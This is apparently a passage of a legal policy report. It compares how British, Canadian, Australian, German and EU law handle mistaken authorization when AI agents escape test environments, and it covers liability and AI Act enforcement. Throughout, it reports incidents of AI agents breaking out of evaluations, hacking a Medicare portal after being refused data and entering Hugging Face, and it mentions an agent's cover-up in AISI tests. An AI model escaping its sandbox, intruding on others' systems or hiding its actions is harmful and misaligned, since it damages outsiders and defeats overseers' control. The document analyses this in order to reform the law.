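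A legislature should add conditions that protect outsiders, such as prompt notice to victims and logs that the agent cannot alter. Anthropic sent notices three days after identifying its first three incidents on 24 July 2026. Lowenstein Sandler recommends considering such logs in light of the agent's cover-up in AISI's tests.

The evaluator should also be free to report what it finds. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. But an evaluator should not receive legal protection in return for openness if its client can block or redact its report.

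Anthropic and Irregular would not have qualified under these conditions, because nobody had verified the isolation, set a scope or monitored the runs live. AISI would probably not have qualified either. AISI had named the networks its agents could attack, but it detected the activity only on the fourth day, when its security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It then contained the activity within about an hour.

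Critics could object that an evaluator careful enough to qualify would rarely be negligent anyway. The main benefit would be certainty, because the evaluator would know before a test what it had to do and could ask a judge to dismiss a weak claim early. That might matter a great deal to a nonprofit that can't afford a trial.

The harder question is whether a qualifying evaluator should still have to compensate the victim. If not, the victim bears the losses from a test that benefits the public and the developer. A fairer rule would protect the evaluator from prosecution and punitive damages, and make the developer pay for the victim's actual losses or insure against them. The developer chooses to have its model tested, or at least to supply it without safeguards, and usually has more money than the evaluator. Developers might respond by giving fewer outsiders access to their models, so a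 legislature adopting this rule might also have to require independent testing.

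## How do other countries treat an honest mistake about permission?

A court in Britain, Canada or Australia would probably acquit the tester who mistyped an internet address and broke into a dentist's server. British and Australian prosecutors would have to prove that he knew he lacked permission, and Canadian prosecutors would have to prove that he acted dishonestly. These countries' statutes are much clearer on this point than the CFAA, under which lawyers can argue about whether the required intent extends to the lack of permission.

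European Union law sets a similar minimum for member states' hacking offences. Its rules for companies differ more from American law, and some of them apply regardless of what a company's staff believed.

### United Kingdom

Section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure unauthorised access to a program or data. The person must know that the access is unauthorised "at the time when he causes the computer to perform the function".

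An unreasonable mistake defeats this charge just as a reasonable one does, because the section depends on what the person actually knew. A tester who assumes that a server is his client's and never looks up the owner is careless, but he does not know that he lacks permission. Parliament could have written "knows or ought to know" but did not. But wilful blindness can count as knowledge in England too.

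Good intentions do not have the same effect. In 2005, a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant. After donating to a tsunami appeal, he had worried that its website was fake and tested it with a web address that might have exposed hidden files. The judge accepted that he had meant no harm but fined him £400, because he knew he had no permission to run such a test.

Under section 17(5) of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control that kind of access and has no consent from anyone who is. The House of Lords read this strictly in a 1999 case about an American Express employee. She was supposed to open only the customer accounts assigned to her, but her login also opened others, and she passed details from those to a fraudster. The Lords held that permission to view one account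 did not cover another of the same kind. On a purely technical reading of *Van Buren*, she would not have exceeded her authorization, because her login opened those accounts. In Britain, if a contractor's agent was allowed to use a hospital's appointment records but also opened its payroll, that access would therefore be unauthorized even if nothing had blocked it. The contractor would be guilty only if it knew the access was unauthorized.

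Sections 3 and 3ZA punish recklessness about an act's consequences, but only if the person knows the act is unauthorised. Section 3 covers acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about doing so, and carries up to ten years in prison. Section 3ZA, which Parliament added in 2015, covers acts that cause or risk serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. It carries up to 14 years, or life in the worst cases. Because both sections require knowledge, they have much the same weakness as the CFAA's reckless damage offence when an agent escapes from a test.

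The engineer who honestly believes that her test is sealed would have a defence to all of these charges. The employee who restarted a test after an earlier escape would probably have one too, unless he was virtually certain that the agent would enter a stranger's system. In that case, a jury could find that he intended it.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya raised this problem two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the firm writes that OpenAI does not appear to have had the intent that section 1 requires. It sees a potential gap in the law and asks whether, and when, it should be a crime to "negligently or recklessly release a system capable of causing real-world cyber harm". The case for criminalising reckless release is stronger, because criminalising negligent release could send an engineer to prison for overlooking an open connection.

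The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, had raised the general problem a year earlier in its discussion paper *AI and the law* (July 2025). It warned that AI systems acting autonomously may cause harm for which no person is liable, partly because many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended. It raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, but did not recommend this or any other reform.

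The political debate is mostly about human security researchers. The Home Office considered a defence for them when it reviewed the Computer Misuse Act between 2021 and 2023, according to Computer Weekly. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised to protect people who responsibly find and disclose security flaws (HSToday, *UK Government to Reform Outdated 35 Year Old Computer Misuse Act*). On 23 February 2026, he said in a written answer that the government's review was ongoing (Parallel Parliament, *Cybersecurity*, 2026). The next day, a committee of MPs debated adding a clause on the subject to another bill (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*). One speaker cited evidence that the United States and Israel had become more resilient by treating researchers more favourably.

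In May, The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported criticism that the planned protections were too limited. One researcher, whose company works with the police, had told a senior officer about entering a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. That assurance doesn't much help someone who has to decide beforehand whether to run a test.

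A defence for people who report security flaws would do little for an AI evaluator whose agent escaped its test environment, and neither would the US Justice Department's policy on good-faith research. A defence based on authorization would help more if it covered people who reasonably believed the system's owner would have consented, but the companies that Claude broke into would hardly have consented to the break-ins.

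### Canada

Canada created its main hacking offence after failing to convict a University of Alberta student who had used the university's computer without permission. Prosecutors had charged him with fraudulently using a telecommunication facility, but in *R v McLaughlin* (1980) the Supreme Court of Canada held that a computer was not a telecommunication facility. Parliament responded in 1985 with what is now section 342.1 of the Criminal Code. It covers anyone who "fraudulently and without colour of right" obtains a computer service, which includes storing or retrieving data. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

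A person has colour of right if he honestly believes in facts that, if true, would justify what he did. Ontario's Court of Appeal explained in *R v DeMarco* (1973), a case about a rented car, that the belief can be wrong in fact or in law if it is honest. It need not be reasonable. Once there is some evidence of such a belief, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

The word "fraudulently" gives a mistaken person further protection. In *Lafrance v The Queen* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a young man had taken a car fraudulently because he took it on purpose, was not mistaken, and knew it was someone else's. The tester who mistyped an address meant to break into a computer, but he was mistaken about whose it was.

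Colour of right especially helps someone who is mistaken about who can give permission. A developer might sincerely think that an Amazon customer is entitled to let a browser agent into Amazon's computers. American courts might treat this as a mistake about the criminal statute, which would not excuse the developer. In Canada, the developer could argue that it honestly believed it had a right under civil law, such as one the customer could pass on. A belief that hacking Amazon was morally justified would not be enough.

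Canadian prosecutors have another option if an agent destroys data. Section 430(1.1) of the Code makes it a crime to wilfully destroy or alter computer data, and "wilfully" includes causing a result recklessly while knowing that it will probably happen. Prosecutors need not prove that anyone intended to enter the computer. An employee who restarted a test knowing that the agent would probably wipe a stranger's files could be guilty, even if he did not want it to. He would not have acted wilfully if he thought there was only a modest chance of this, and colour of right is a defence to this offence too.

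### Australia

Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code makes it a federal offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, punishable by up to two years in prison. The defendant must intend to cause the access and know that it is unauthorised. Data is restricted if an access control system, such as a password, protects it. A person causes the access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, so someone who starts an agent could easily count.

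The federal Code keeps Australia's traditional requirement of a reasonable mistake only for strict liability offences. For an offence that requires knowledge, section 9.1 excuses a defendant whose mistaken belief rules out that knowledge. The jury may consider whether the belief was reasonable, but only in deciding whether the defendant really held it. For the offence of impairing data by modifying it, recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the defendant must still know that the modification is unauthorised.

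Prosecutors may have to apply these rules to OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and messages that the government released to parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

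OpenAI told the government that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said there was no evidence that it had accessed personal information. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) describes the break-in as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Hollingworth (2026) reports that three other government systems may have been compromised.

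OpenAI has called these "actions we did not intend", which describes OpenAI's intention but not whether the agent thought it had permission. If the agent did think so, it was probably mistaken about the scope of its research task. That mistake would be hard to defend, because when one agency has just refused to give a researcher non-public data, the researcher has little reason to think that another agency is offering it.

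The timing makes it hard to prove that OpenAI knew about the break-in when it happened in June. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, nearly two months later, during a review of billions of runs. An employee who first learned of the break-in then did not knowingly cause it. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and staff there saw the message the next day.

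Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) quotes Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, who thinks Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company". Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, suggests that the offence in section 478.1 could be relevant, but calls AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind" because a prosecutor would have to prove a person's or company's state of mind. The prosecution would also have to show that an access control system protected the internal files, which is difficult because the portal was open to the public.

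The Australian Code may make it easier to attribute knowledge to a company. Under section 12.3, a company has the required state of mind if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly permitted the offence, and a prosecutor can prove this by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law. Evidence that OpenAI habitually ignored escapes could therefore matter more in an Australian court than in an American one. But Parliament designed the rule for offences that a company's employees or agents commit, and it is unclear how it applies when only software acted.

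Albanese said the break-in would have "legal consequences" and assigned a taskforce to consider how law enforcement and parliament should respond. OpenAI apologised and announced its own taskforce, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and new national standards may require AI companies to report when they hack someone by mistake.

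### The European Union's hacking rules

These laws are similar partly because of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. It requires countries to make it a crime to access a computer system intentionally and "without right". The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia have all joined. The drafters left the exact meaning of "intentionally" to each country.

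EU Directive 2013/40/EU obliges member states to adopt a similar rule. They must punish intentional access without right, at least where the intruder gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. Access is without right if neither the owner nor another right holder has authorised it and national law does not permit it. According to its introductory notes, the Directive does not impose criminal liability on people who lack criminal intent, such as someone who did not know that access was unauthorised. The notes do not require this ignorance to be reasonable.

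Member states may be stricter, and they define intent differently. German courts, for instance, treat a person as acting intentionally if he recognised that a result was possible and accepted it. This could matter for the employee who restarted a test after an earlier escape. A prosecutor could argue that he accepted the risk of a break-in and so violated section 202a of the German Criminal Code, which punishes getting past security to reach data meant for someone else. If he sincerely trusted that it would not happen again, he was only negligent, and the section does not punish negligence.

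### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by their defective products whether or not they were careless, so liability doesn't depend on what anyone believed. It counts software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

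Suppose a family buys a household agent in 2027 and asks it to clear old files from their computer. The agent mistakes a neighbour's drive on a shared network for theirs and deletes his photographs. The neighbour would have to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that this caused his loss. If the technology were too complex for him to prove this without excessive difficulty, a court could presume it, though the manufacturer could present evidence to the contrary. The agent's sincere belief that the drive belonged to the family would be no defence, and might be good evidence of the defect.

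The Directive would not help most victims of the 2026 break-ins. Only individuals can claim, so a hacked company cannot. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Copying someone's chat histories does not destroy or corrupt them. The Directive also excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. A manufacturer is not liable for a product it has not yet marketed or put into service, which excludes most tests of unreleased models from liability.

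In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. Business claimants could have used it too. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

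Hacked companies must therefore rely on national law, which varies. French law generally requires anyone at fault to compensate for the harm they cause, including purely financial loss. Germany's general rule on negligence covers harm to property and certain other rights, but not purely financial loss. A German company could also sue over a breach of the hacking statute, but it would have to prove the intent that the statute requires, so an honest mistake would again be a defence.

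### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The EU may punish the two companies under its AI Act even if none of their victims sues. The Commission's AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and has sent both of them requests for information about the break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests cover topics such as security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

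Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to Bloomberg's sources (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best argument is probably that the Act does not cover testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses this exclusion in an analysis of internally used models. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work and that nobody had foreseen agents escaping from tests. He thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI,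 Anthropic* (2026)).

An anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but could do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. That argument depends on where the effects were felt, whereas the testing exemption in Article 2(8) depends on what a company was doing and when, and has no exception for tests that go wrong. Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it fits an escape poorly.

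The Commission has a better argument under the Act's Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise from a model's development. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for OpenAI's unreleased research model, because the exemption would no longer cover Sol if it was already on the market at the time. Apollo Research goes further and argues that the Act can apply once a company starts using a system internally.

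The Commission can fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" broke the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic could therefore face a fine even if its staff sincerely believed their tests were sealed, provided a careful company would have checked. Both companies may also have an argument based on timing, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, after the break-ins. But the duties had applied since August 2025.

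### How the criminal rules compare

The table covers the main offence of unauthorised access in each country. The EU entry describes the minimum that member states must enact, and Germany is included as an example of one.

| Country | Mental state required | Effect of an honest mistake about permission | Effect if the mistake was unreasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Intends to secure access and knows that it is unauthorised | Defeats the charge | Still defeats it, but a jury may doubt that the belief was honest |
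| Canada | Acts fraudulently and without colour of right | Defeats the charge, even if the mistake is about civil law | Still defeats it if the belief was sincere |
| Australia | Intends to cause access and knows that it is unauthorised | Defeats the charge | Still defeats it; reasonableness is only evidence of whether the belief was real |
| European Union | Acts intentionally and without right | The Directive does not require punishment | The same, though national law may be stricter |
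| Germany | Acts intentionally, which includes accepting a risk that the person has recognised | Defeats the charge | Still defeats it, unless the person saw that permission might be missing and accepted that |
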